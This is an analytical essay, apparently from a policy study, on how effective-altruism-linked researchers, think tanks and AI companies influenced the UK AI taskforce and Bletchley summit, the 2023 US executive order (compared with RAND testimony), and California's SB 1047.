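The idea of a taskforce seems to have started outside the AI safety network. The earliest document in the sequence is *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo from December 2022 by the AI Council, a committee of outside experts who advised ministers. The council warned that Britain had fallen behind American and Chinese companies in large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and that depending on foreign suppliers would leave public services and security agencies exposed. It urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" and to use public contracts to help British companies grow. It discussed dangers including bias, false information and hostile states that might use models to find software flaws, but not human extinction. Its main remedy was for Britain to have its own model.

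Ministers announced the taskforce three months later in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and security strategy. The government wanted it to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that analysts hoped the taskforce would call for a sovereign large language model.

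The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March, and Hogarth's April essay could not have prompted the taskforce, which was announced nine days before the letter. The AI Council's memo could have, since it came before the announcement and used nearly the same phrase. According to *AI Council*, a page by the Cambridge machine learning group ML@CL, the council also wrote to the science minister in December. This doesn't prove that the council caused the taskforce, because officials may already have been planning one, but it does show that people with no interest in extinction risk had enough reason to want it.

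The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), also came too early for the pause letter to have shaped it. Ministers proposed no new laws at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, and would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In September 2023, Politico published an investigation into effective altruism's influence on Sunak's AI policy. It started with the white paper and wrote that ministers had dealt with existential risk in four words: high impact, low probability.

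Ministers wanted a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) and biological risk. An earlier Conservative government had already written in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of such systems seriously. Whitehall had therefore acknowledged the concern before ChatGPT, but had given it hardly any money or staff.

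The pause letter itself produced little policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Bengio signed on 29 March, the day of the white paper, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter also asked developers and policymakers for seven other measures, including new regulators, audits, liability for harm, tracking of computing power and public funding for technical safety research. By November the British government had clearly delivered only the funding, and had made no move towards a pause. One request out of eight is low preference attainment, although this count would miss any effect the letter had on how seriously ministers took the subject.

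### Eight weeks in which the aim changed

In mid-April the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay. He warned that "God-like AI" could escape human control and bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). He wanted companies to cooperate instead of racing, accept some government oversight, and spend more on alignment, the research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

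The cabinet discussed AI the following week. According to the UK government, ministers agreed that AI could be transformative, that they had to keep the public's confidence, and that regulation should protect people without preventing innovation. They could have reached these conclusions without reading Hogarth. The plan they announced on 24 April for the first £100 million also followed the AI Council's line. The money would go to infrastructure and to buying AI for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but as a way to win public trust.

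By 18 June the taskforce's job had changed. When the UK government announced Hogarth as chair, it named safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. This research would inform international standards for safety and security. The government did not mention pilots in public services in the announcement, although Sunak still spoke of AI's value to the economy.

The change happened within eight weeks, and several people could claim some credit for it. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) repeated that list. Sunak called AI safety increasingly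 an international endeavour that Britain was well placed to lead, and the executives agreed to work with the taskforce. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

On 30 May, six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which all three executives signed. Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully" at the risk. Politico attributed his response to a burst of media coverage set off by the pause letter, Hogarth's essay and the extinction statement. That explanation is reasonable, but the extinction statement can't have introduced Sunak to the idea, because he had put his name to the words "existential threats" the week before.

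Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, eight days after the extinction statement. That is a short time to conceive a summit and prepare the Americans for it, so it seems more likely that his office already had the plan and that the statement made it easier to announce. Cabinet papers could settle the question, but they normally stay closed for twenty years.

Some existing advisers were unhappy with the direction of the debate. The AI Council wrote to the technology secretary in June, and ML@CL lists the letter as a warning about "simplistic narratives" around AI. The council was already in a weak position, as ministers had thanked it for its expertise in the white paper and said they would review its role. Adler found that the American government chose which arms control experts to listen to, and something similar may have happened here. When ministers picked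 Hogarth in June, they knew his views, because he had published them in a national newspaper nine weeks earlier. His appointment is better evidence that Sunak already wanted a chair with those views than that Hogarth had persuaded him.

### Matt Clifford as a go-between

Clifford was involved at almost every stage. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. In their December memo, the AI Council's members had planned a roundtable with ARIA for January 2023. He may have heard about the proposal for a national capability there, before it had much to do with safety. In April, ministers asked him to advise on the taskforce until they found a chair. Over the summer, he and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, became Sunak's representatives in preparing the summit.

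At the Effective Altruism Global conference in London that June, Politico reported, he encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take secondments there, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that were familiar to his audience. He also advised against hyping apocalyptic risks to policymakers, since it was not usually an effective strategy.

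Politico presented Clifford as apparently sympathetic to the movement's arguments. A government spokesperson replied that he was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Both descriptions fit what he did. He knew the officials and the safety researchers, and told the researchers how to get in, so he could matter a lot to the network without belonging to it.

### Recruits, partners and a briefing at No. 10

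Hogarth began recruiting in June with a public appeal to AI specialists and safety researchers, in which he cited the extinction statement. Someone shared the taskforce's advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum. An unnamed AI safety researcher told Politico that effective altruists were "scrambling" to take part in the taskforce and the summit.

He measured his progress by his team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research rather than by number of staff. He reported about 50 years in the first progress report, in September, and 150 in the second, at the end of October. These totals can't be converted into a headcount, but they show how quickly the government acquired expertise.

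Politico found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the four organisations that Hogarth named as partners in September. ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety worked directly on catastrophic risk, but the Collective Intelligence Project worked on new ways to govern powerful technology, so the three did not share a single agenda despite their similar funding. Politico concluded from the taskforce's partners, advisers and new name that existential risk had come to dominate British AI policy. The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced it, and its spokesperson said that the strategy extended to "ensuring the technology's benefits can be harnessed".

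Many of the appointments have a simpler explanation. In mid-2023 few people outside the AI companies had tested models for dangerous abilities, and a good number of those few worked at places like ARC Evals. A chair who needed tests ready for November would probably have gone to them whatever he thought of effective altruism. If so, the network gained its influence by training people before anyone in government asked for them, rather than by persuading a minister, which is close to what Kingdon would predict.

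The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's efforts to persuade the government are the most clearly recorded. In July it joined GovAI, academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft in publishing a paper on regulating frontier models. They explored licensing, under which a company would need permission to build or release the most powerful models. The centre then presented the paper at No. 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and two senior officials from the technology department. Politico learned of the meeting from the centre's August update. The centre was also arranging to second Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, to the department for one day a week before the summit. She was already advising several of the department's teams informally.

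Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had misgivings about such secondments. He told Politico that researchers could not be trusted to be objective if they had deep connections with the bodies they were trying to regulate. Whittlestone replied that she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

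The government later accepted this briefing's way of describing the problem but not its most controversial remedy, licensing. In September it adopted the word "frontier" for both the taskforce and the summit. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, which was the position in the March white paper.

Even the word "frontier" is hard to credit to the think tanks alone. Company staff had helped to write the paper, and in July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Because the network and the companies were using the same vocabulary in the same month, their influence can't be told apart by date.

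### How the summit got its subject

Officials published the summit's scope in September, in an introductory paper that the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023) lists among the summit documents. They restricted the meeting to frontier AI and to the dangers of misuse, for example to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of losing control over advanced systems. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international and domestic processes could deal with those better.

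This scope was close to what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI wanted, and it also made diplomatic sense. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, the G7 had begun its own process on advanced AI, and the Global Partnership on AI had been working on responsible use since 2020. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes British involvement in all three. A government that wanted to lead needed a subject on which others had not yet taken the lead, and the most extreme risks were one such subject. Sunak could therefore have chosen the same scope without being briefed by anyone who worried about extinction.

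Only a prime minister could invite heads of government to a British summit, let an outside chair report directly to him, or send a personal representative to foreign capitals. Sunak also invited China, although Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. He spent a good deal of his own time on the event, and after the closing session he interviewed Elon Musk on stage. *OK, Doomer* (GZERO Media, 2023) describes Musk as the summit's biggest celebrity draw. The network's members could suggest such steps, but they could not have held a summit if Sunak had lost interest in July.

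Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were particularly concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying disinformation. They agreed that developers of the most powerful systems had an especially strong responsibility to test them for safety. The signatories promised to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop national policies and meet again, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

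The declaration's wording shows some signs of the network's ideas. Delegates referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and "alignment" was a specialist term that most diplomats would not have used a year earlier. But the declaration contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", and delegates also listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters governments needed to address. China, the United States and the European Union all had to approve the text, so it was unlikely to reflect only one group's views.

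The phrase "responsible capability scaling" may be more informative about the network's influence. Before the summit, seven companies, from Amazon to OpenAI, published their safety policies under nine headings that the British government had supplied. This phrase was the first heading, and it meant a plan for adding safeguards as models become more capable. ARC Evals had already been promoting almost the same idea under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first such policy in September. The phrase is distinctive and ARC Evals' version came first, so the network probably supplied the idea. But Anthropic was a company as well as an ally of ARC Evals, so this is also evidence of industry influence.

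On 2 November the government launched the AI Safety Institute, with the taskforce as its core and Hogarth as chair. Rachovitsa calls it the world's first state-backed body dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced AI models. Ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Of all the British decisions, this one fits least well into a simple split between outside lobbyists and the government they lobbied, because by November several of the people who wanted a permanent testing body were on the public payroll and had spent months building one.

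### Whether distant risks crowded out present ones

Many researchers and campaigners thought Sunak had chosen the wrong subject. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Politico that talk of existential risk was "a really dangerous distraction" from the harm AI was already doing. She thought the emphasis on frontier models also helped the companies, because it implied that the people building the models had to take part in the discussions. Jack Stilgoe, who helped lead policy work at the research programme Responsible AI, feared that a narrow range of interests might capture the taskforce, and described alignment as "a false solution to an imaginary problem". Before the summit, more than a hundred organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter that called it a missed opportunity and complained that the people AI affected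 most had little place in it.

US Vice President Kamala Harris made a related point in London on the day the summit opened. When an elderly man loses his healthcare because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him? AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously, but argued in a later position paper that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

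An accusation of capture also came from inside the AI safety field. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company in which Hogarth had invested, told Politico that people in the movement had become "very subservient to the AI companies" through their close ties. Michael Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, disagreed, saying that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current labs existed and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections. Spokespeople for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that both worked on near-term as well as long-term risks.

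To show crowding out, the critics would need to identify something the government would otherwise have done. Their best evidence is the government's delay in replying to the more than 400 people and organisations that had responded to the white paper, which dealt with fairness, transparency and people's ability to challenge an AI's decision. The UK government said it postponed its reply until after the summit so that it could take the outcomes into account. It published the reply in February 2024, so the work most relevant to present harms waited several months for the work on frontier risk.

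Ministers had already decided against new laws in March, before the extinction statement and before Hogarth had any official role. They had no bill on algorithmic discrimination to drop in favour of a summit. Judging by the April and June announcements, the safety agenda seems to have displaced the plan to develop sovereign models and use them in public services. That was a loss for the AI Council and for companies that hoped to sell to the health service more than for campaigners against bias. Critics may well be right that the safety agenda also drew press coverage and officials' time away from bias, but the dates of these events can't show that.

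### Whether the lobbying or the world had changed

Belfield gave Politico a different interpretation from its own. He said think tanks concerned with existential risk had been petitioning the British government for years about pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Ministers were now more receptive, but "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse."

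The record before 2023 supports him. In 2021 officials acknowledged the long-term risk but spent very little on it. Two years later, many of the same researchers were making broadly the same arguments in meetings at No. 10. The technology had changed much more than the arguments, so ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the new reception, as Haas's theory would also suggest.

The arrival of ChatGPT explains why governments paid attention to AI in 2023, but not why they responded so differently. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy concerns. European legislators added rules on foundation models to the AI Act, which they were already drafting. In the autumn of 2023, only Britain convened a global summit on catastrophic risk and set up a state body to test for it.

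Britain's network is one possible reason for the difference. It included think tanks in London, Oxford and Cambridge, some employing former civil servants, and Clifford as a go-between. Britain also had Google DeepMind's headquarters, a prime minister with a strong interest in technology, and a wish to show that it still had influence after leaving the European Union. All of these were in place by the spring of 2023, so the order of events cannot show which one mattered. The most promising way to find out is to study the switch from public service pilots to safety research between 24 April and 18 June, because ministers already had a complete, funded plan for the pilots and changed its purpose. Notes of what Clifford, Hassabis and Sunak's own advisers told him in those eight weeks would show whose argument he acted on.

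## Comparison of texts: RAND's recommendations and the 2023 US executive order

The record of the British case stops at unpublished conversations, but RAND's recommendations and the US executive order are both public and can be compared. On 19 September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Biden signed the order on 30 October. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the order "captures all six".

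That gives a preference-attainment score of six out of six, which is too high, though by how much depends on what counts as a match.

### What Alstott asked for

Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House before he joined RAND, and he told the senators that his opinions were his own. Alstott (2023) argued in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that a government needs to watch when someone assembles the chips, when a company trains the model, and when the company releases it. He wrote that nobody can stop a model from spreading once a company has published all of it online.

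Four of his recommendations concerned AI itself. He said owners of large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, should report them to the government, secure them, and check the identity of customers who run very large computations on them. Companies should protect their most powerful models from theft, and he suggested applying this duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those models should also be independently assessed before training, during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and officials could hold back a model until its developer had fixed the problems. He also wanted a safe harbour that would let companies and agencies share safety problems without fear of legal penalty.

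The other two recommendations concerned gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. One was that sellers of the service, and of the machines that do it, should check who their customers are. The other was that the government should require screening of any synthetic DNA above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs (the "letters" of the genetic code), for sequences that could cause disease. Alstott included gene synthesis in his testimony about AI because he thought AI would help people design a pathogen and cheaper machines would help them make one.

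He was less sure of the size of this danger at the hearing than in his written statement, which describes existing models as already able to assist with attacks that would cause pandemics. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about the risk, he replied that RAND was still measuring it in an experiment that compared teams with and without AI, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (2023). The results, which RAND published the following January, showed no statistically significant difference between the teams' plans.

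### The two texts side by side

The recommendations combine several demands, so the table splits them into twelve. A demand counts as adopted if Biden imposed the same duty or used the same figure. It counts as weakened if he narrowed it or replaced a duty with a disclosure, a guideline or a condition on grants. It counts as absent if nothing in the text published in the Federal Register serves the same purpose.

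| Alstott's demand | Nearest text in the order | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters | 4.2(a)(ii): owners report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Adopted |
| The duty starts at about 10,000 advanced chips | 4.2(b)(ii): it starts at 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | Weakened |
| Clusters have adequate cybersecurity | 4.2(a)(i): model developers describe their protections; cluster owners have no such duty | Weakened |
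| Clusters check customers who run very large computations | 4.2(c)–(d): the Commerce Department proposes rules on foreign customers only | Weakened |
| Developers protect powerful models from theft | 4.2(a)(i)(A)–(B): developers report what protections they have | Weakened |
| The line for powerful models is 10^26 operations | 4.2(b)(i): 10^26 operations | Adopted |
| Independent assessors examine the models | 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report the results of their own red-team tests | Weakened |
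| Officials can hold back unsafe models | 4.4(a)(i)(B): the Homeland Security secretary writes a report with recommendations on regulation | Absent |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | 4.3(a)(v): an advisory board; 8(b)(iv): a programme for tracking clinical errors | Absent |
| Gene synthesis firms check their customers | 4.4(b)(i)(B): customer screening forms part of a framework that firms are encouraged to follow | Weakened |
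| Screening of synthetic DNA is compulsory | 4.4(b)(iii): researchers with federal life-science grants buy from firms that follow the framework | Weakened |
| The government supports a common, up-to-date screening system | 4.4(b)(i)–(ii): standard methods, continuing identification of dangerous sequences, secure databases | Adopted |

The degree of overlap between the two documents depends on how it is measured. Of the twelve demands, three appear in the order intact, seven appear in weaker form, and two are absent. The order addresses five of Alstott's six subjects, with no provision for a safe harbour, but Biden adopted none of the six in full.

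Cruz could reach six only by counting one of the order's provisions as the safe harbour. The advisory board fits poorly because its members advise the Homeland Security secretary on how AI affects critical infrastructure, and nobody gains legal protection by talking to it. The programme for clinical errors is closer. It collects incidents through Patient Safety Organizations, to which hospitals already report mistakes in confidence, and circulates the lessons. But it covers only AI in health care, so a company that found its model helping with a pathogen could not use it. Cruz's letter does not compare individual provisions, and a footnote only tells the reader to compare the hearing with the order.

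He also opposed the order, arguing in his letter that it would let officials control AI and restrict speech. The claim that section 4 had an outside author suited that argument. His opposition doesn't make him wrong about RAND's involvement, but it meant the figure of six needed checking.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Alstott's threshold is a number of chips and the order's is a number of operations per second, so comparing them requires a conversion. The conversion depends on precision, the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number, because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. The order refers to "integer or floating-point operations" but does not specify their precision.

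The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, has a published peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly used for training at the time. Reaching 10^20 operations a second would therefore take about 100,000 chips.

| Chip and precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 | Multiple of Alstott's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (the previous model), 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | about 320,000 | 32 |
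| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 | 10 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 | 5 |
| H100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 | 2.5 |

The last row uses Nvidia's most favorable figure, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Even on that reading, the order's threshold was two and a half times Alstott's, and on the most natural reading it was ten times as high.

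Training runs usually reach only a fraction of a chip's peak speed. Assuming a third, a cluster of 40,000 H100s working at 16-bit precision would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations. Its owner could host the training of a model large enough to report without having to report the cluster. The rule on foreign customers had the same gap. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a training run counted only if it passed both the threshold of 10^26 operations and the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so the rule would not have covered a foreign company that rented those 40,000 chips.

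The drafters may have chosen 10^20 operations per second by starting from the model threshold of 10^26 operations and asking what hardware could reach it in a reasonable time. At a third of peak speed, a 10^20 cluster would take about five weeks, whereas 10,000 H100s would take almost a year. Whatever the drafters' reasoning, the difference in unit and size shows that nobody copied this provision from the testimony. As chips get faster, a limit in operations per second covers clusters with fewer chips, while a limit of 10,000 chips allows more unreported computing power.

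### Why the order was weaker than the testimony

The most important difference is that Biden's order gave no one the power to hold back a model. In answering Hassan, Alstott proposed that officials check certain models and then "give a green light or a red light". Under the order, a company that trained a model above 10^26 operations and found in its own tests that the model helped amateurs make a weapon had to tell the government, but could then release it. The closest it came to such a power was to ask the Homeland Security secretary for a report within 180 days, with recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

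The limits of existing law may explain why the order did not require licenses for AI models. Alstott was speaking to senators, who can create new powers, while Biden had to work with powers that Congress had already granted. Biden required the reports on models and clusters under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry, but no law let him require licenses. This explanation is simpler than reading the omission as a defeat for the network, or as evidence that officials had their own view and took from RAND only what suited it.

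Limits on the president's legal authority also explain most of the other weakened items. Biden based the cloud customer rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad, so they covered only foreign customers. He had no general power over private buyers of DNA, so he used the terms that federal agencies set for their research grants. A safe harbour that protected companies from lawsuits or competition law would probably have needed Congress too.

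If legal limits explain the weakened provisions, those provisions are little evidence of how persuasive RAND was. A drafter who agreed with all of the testimony might have written much the same order. The cluster threshold is an exception, because the law did not require 10^20 instead of 10^19.

### Older sources for the same ideas

Several of Alstott's subjects had a history in government before he testified, so some of the matches in the table were probably coming anyway.

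The check on cloud customers is the clearest case of the 2023 order building on existing policy. On 19 January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent American computing services. Biden's drafters cited it, borrowed its definitions and extended it to AI training. The 2023 order likewise directed officials to incorporate existing government guidance on gene synthesis. The health department had been advising firms to screen DNA orders since 2010.

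The most likely source of the order's provisions on testing models is a set of promises that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to test for dangers including help with biological and other weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to affect the outside world, and models that copy themselves. Biden's order requires companies to report the results of tests for the same four dangers, listed in the same sequence. Alstott's testimony has no such list. The companies also promised to guard their unreleased models against theft and to share information about risks, which covers parts of two more of his recommendations.

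The order's drafters seem to have turned a voluntary promise into a duty to report. Biden also wrote in section 11 that he wanted other countries to support commitments like those the companies had made. People from the network may have helped shape the July promises, and Anthropic was close to some of those people, but White House staff negotiated the promises and companies signed them two months before the hearing.

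Others at the hearing already knew most of the remaining ideas. Before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney mentioned proposals to test new models before release and to track powerful chips. Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET, supported DNA screening for nearly the opposite reason to Alstott's. He thought the information needed to make a pathogen was already easy to get, so chatbots changed little and other safeguards, such as screening, probably deserved priority.

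The reporting requirements based on computing power, which cover both models and clusters, have no obvious precedent in earlier US executive orders or in the voluntary commitments companies made in July 2023. They are the part of the order that RAND and the wider network have the strongest claim to have influenced.

### The origin of the number 10^26

The most striking similarity between the two texts is that both use the figure of 10^26 operations. Alstott gave it in his written testimony, and it appeared in the order six weeks later. In the hearing itself, he spoke only of models "several times larger than any AI system made today".

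How strongly the match suggests copying depends on how likely two people were to pick 10^26 independently. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the largest known model at the time. A drafter who wanted reports only on future models would look for a round number above that, and the next power of ten is 10^26. A match on an odd figure such as 4 × 10^25 would be far stronger evidence of copying. Still, a drafter could have chosen a different round number. In December 2023 European negotiators settled on 10^25 for the strictest tier of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which covered some models that fell below the US threshold.

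Alstott didn't say where he got the number, and he may not have been the first to propose it. The July paper on regulating frontier models, which GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped write, had already discussed using computing power to decide which models a government should regulate. His testimony also builds on evidence Matheny gave Congress earlier in the year. An official in Washington could have got the idea from RAND, GovAI or a company, or by calculating the number independently.

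Alstott's September testimony could even have repeated the number from a draft of the order, if he was in touch with former colleagues who were writing it. He had left the White House recently enough that another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), remarked that the two of them had got out of government "not that long ago".

The order's other figures suggest that Alstott's testimony was not a direct source. The testimony doesn't contain the lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological data, and it sets the cluster limit differently. The order also doesn't use Alstott's terms "frontier", "safe harbor" or "know-your-customer", and it calls the most powerful systems "dual-use foundation models". If RAND's wording reached the final text, it came through another document.

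### What RAND staff did

Politico reported in December 2023 that such documents existed. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) credited Schreckinger's colleague Brendan Bordelon with finding RAND's "fingerprints" on the order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. The news aggregator Best of AI described the sources as an AI researcher and a recording.

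The researcher, whom Politico did not name, complained in a passage reproduced by Liberty Nation, a conservative site, that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions", "rather than simply helping the Biden administration draft and implement its own priorities". On this view, RAND had become an "influence operation". Critics also pointed to RAND's funding, which included at least $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

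According to Cruz, Matheny said days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped with it, and a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday described the work as part of RAND's normal business of doing and sharing research. A RAND spokesperson has since said that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order.

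These accounts differ less than their tone suggests, since everyone accepts that RAND staff contributed before Biden signed the order. They disagree about whether RAND proposed the reporting rules to officials who hadn't thought of them, or wrote down rules that officials had already decided they wanted. RAND runs four federally funded research centres, and agencies regularly ask it for analysis, so a request for draft language would not have been unusual. The researcher drew the right distinction, but only dated drafts and the messages sent with them could show which RAND did.

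Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a different account when Allen interviewed him in December 2024, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Allen told him that a panellist had said the order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights seemed to come from a different administration than a later memorandum on national security. Buchanan replied that the same people had written all three. He traced the order to the Blueprint, a non-binding 2022 paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems, and called the order a way of "making it more concrete". He credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team in the White House science office.

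The order's text partly supports Buchanan. Biden cited the Blueprint and drew on it for the rules agencies must follow when they use AI in ways that affect people's rights. But the Blueprint does not account for the order's computing thresholds, and Buchanan had been asked whether Biden's policies were consistent, not who had helped write them. An official also has reason to present a president's order as the president's own. Buchanan's account and Politico's can both be true if his colleagues asked RAND for help with a few pages of a much longer document. Buchanan and Matheny had both worked at CSET, but the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* pointed out that such ties do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated their views.

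Politico's account also undermines the test that Cruz relied on. Preference attainment assumes that a group states its demands and a government then responds. If RAND staff were already sending drafts to the White House in September, the testimony and the order came out of the same discussions, and they would be likely to overlap whoever had the ideas first. Alstott may have been telling senators about rules he had helped to write, and asking them for the powers the president lacked. That would fit the table fairly well, since the two absent items are among those that most needed Congress.

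Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain in detail its part in the order and to name every employee or consultant who had worked on it. The public can start to request papers from Biden's White House under the Presidential Records Act in January 2030. A dated draft of section 4.2 that names its author would be better evidence of who wrote it than any comparison of the published texts.

### The rest of the order

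Sections 4.2 and 4.4 take up about four and a half of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, so most of the order would have come from elsewhere even if RAND staff had written all the provisions in the table.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a more careful count, based on a line-by-line reading of the order. It lists 150 separate requirements for federal bodies and puts 23 of them (15%) under safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The largest single group, with 21 requirements, is about hiring AI specialists into the government.

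Alstott's recommendations cover only some of those 23. The Stanford team's spreadsheet counts each numbered paragraph of section 4.2 as one or two requirements. By that count, the provisions that correspond to his testimony amount to roughly a dozen requirements, about 8% of the total.

The remaining provisions cover matters he never raised. Biden told the State Department to speed up visas for AI researchers and the Labor Department to explain that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants and may discriminate against them. The order also gave other agencies tasks on patents, the electricity grid, health care, privacy and robocalls. Much of this follows the civil rights and consumer concerns of the Blueprint, and of the campaigners who thought that talk of extinction distracted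 governments from present harms. The order devotes more pages to these concerns than to the network's.

The network may deserve some credit outside section 4. For example, CSET had published research on how immigration rules affect the supply of AI researchers. But technology companies and universities had wanted easier visas for years, so it is hard to see what difference CSET's research made.

Counting requirements also gives mild and strict instructions equal weight, and the Stanford researchers warned that their raw numbers do not give the full picture. Safety ranks higher by other measures, such as deadlines, which they found were fixed for 90% of the requirements in section 4, against 64% for civil rights and 50% for both workers and privacy. Most of the order told agencies to write guidance or reports, whereas section 4.2 required private companies to hand over information they would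 have preferred to keep. The part RAND contributed to was small, but it was among the few with legal force against AI developers.

That force was hard to observe from outside. In January 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that her department was using the Defense Production Act to make companies report each new large language model they trained and its safety results. Stanford HAI still marked the requirement as "in progress" when it last updated its spreadsheet, in June 2024, because the department had not revealed which companies had to comply.

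## Legislative record: California's SB 1047

California publishes every version of a bill, the staff analysis for each committee hearing, the names of organisations that register for or against it, and the votes, whereas the drafts of Biden's order will not be public for years. For SB 1047, these records show what changed and often who asked for the change. They show much less about the months before Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024.

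The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors but does not identify who wrote the first draft. Wiener had already proposed safety rules for the largest models and a public computing cluster in SB 294, an outline he published in September 2023. That was six weeks before Biden's order, so he did not get the plan from the order, although he may well have got the figure of 10^26 operations from it.

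The sponsors clearly helped write the bill. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the purpose of one obscure exemption "according to the author and sponsors", so its staff had asked the sponsors what the text meant. But the same staff then rewrote much of the bill themselves, and Anthropic had a large part in the last round of changes, so by August at least four groups had helped write it.

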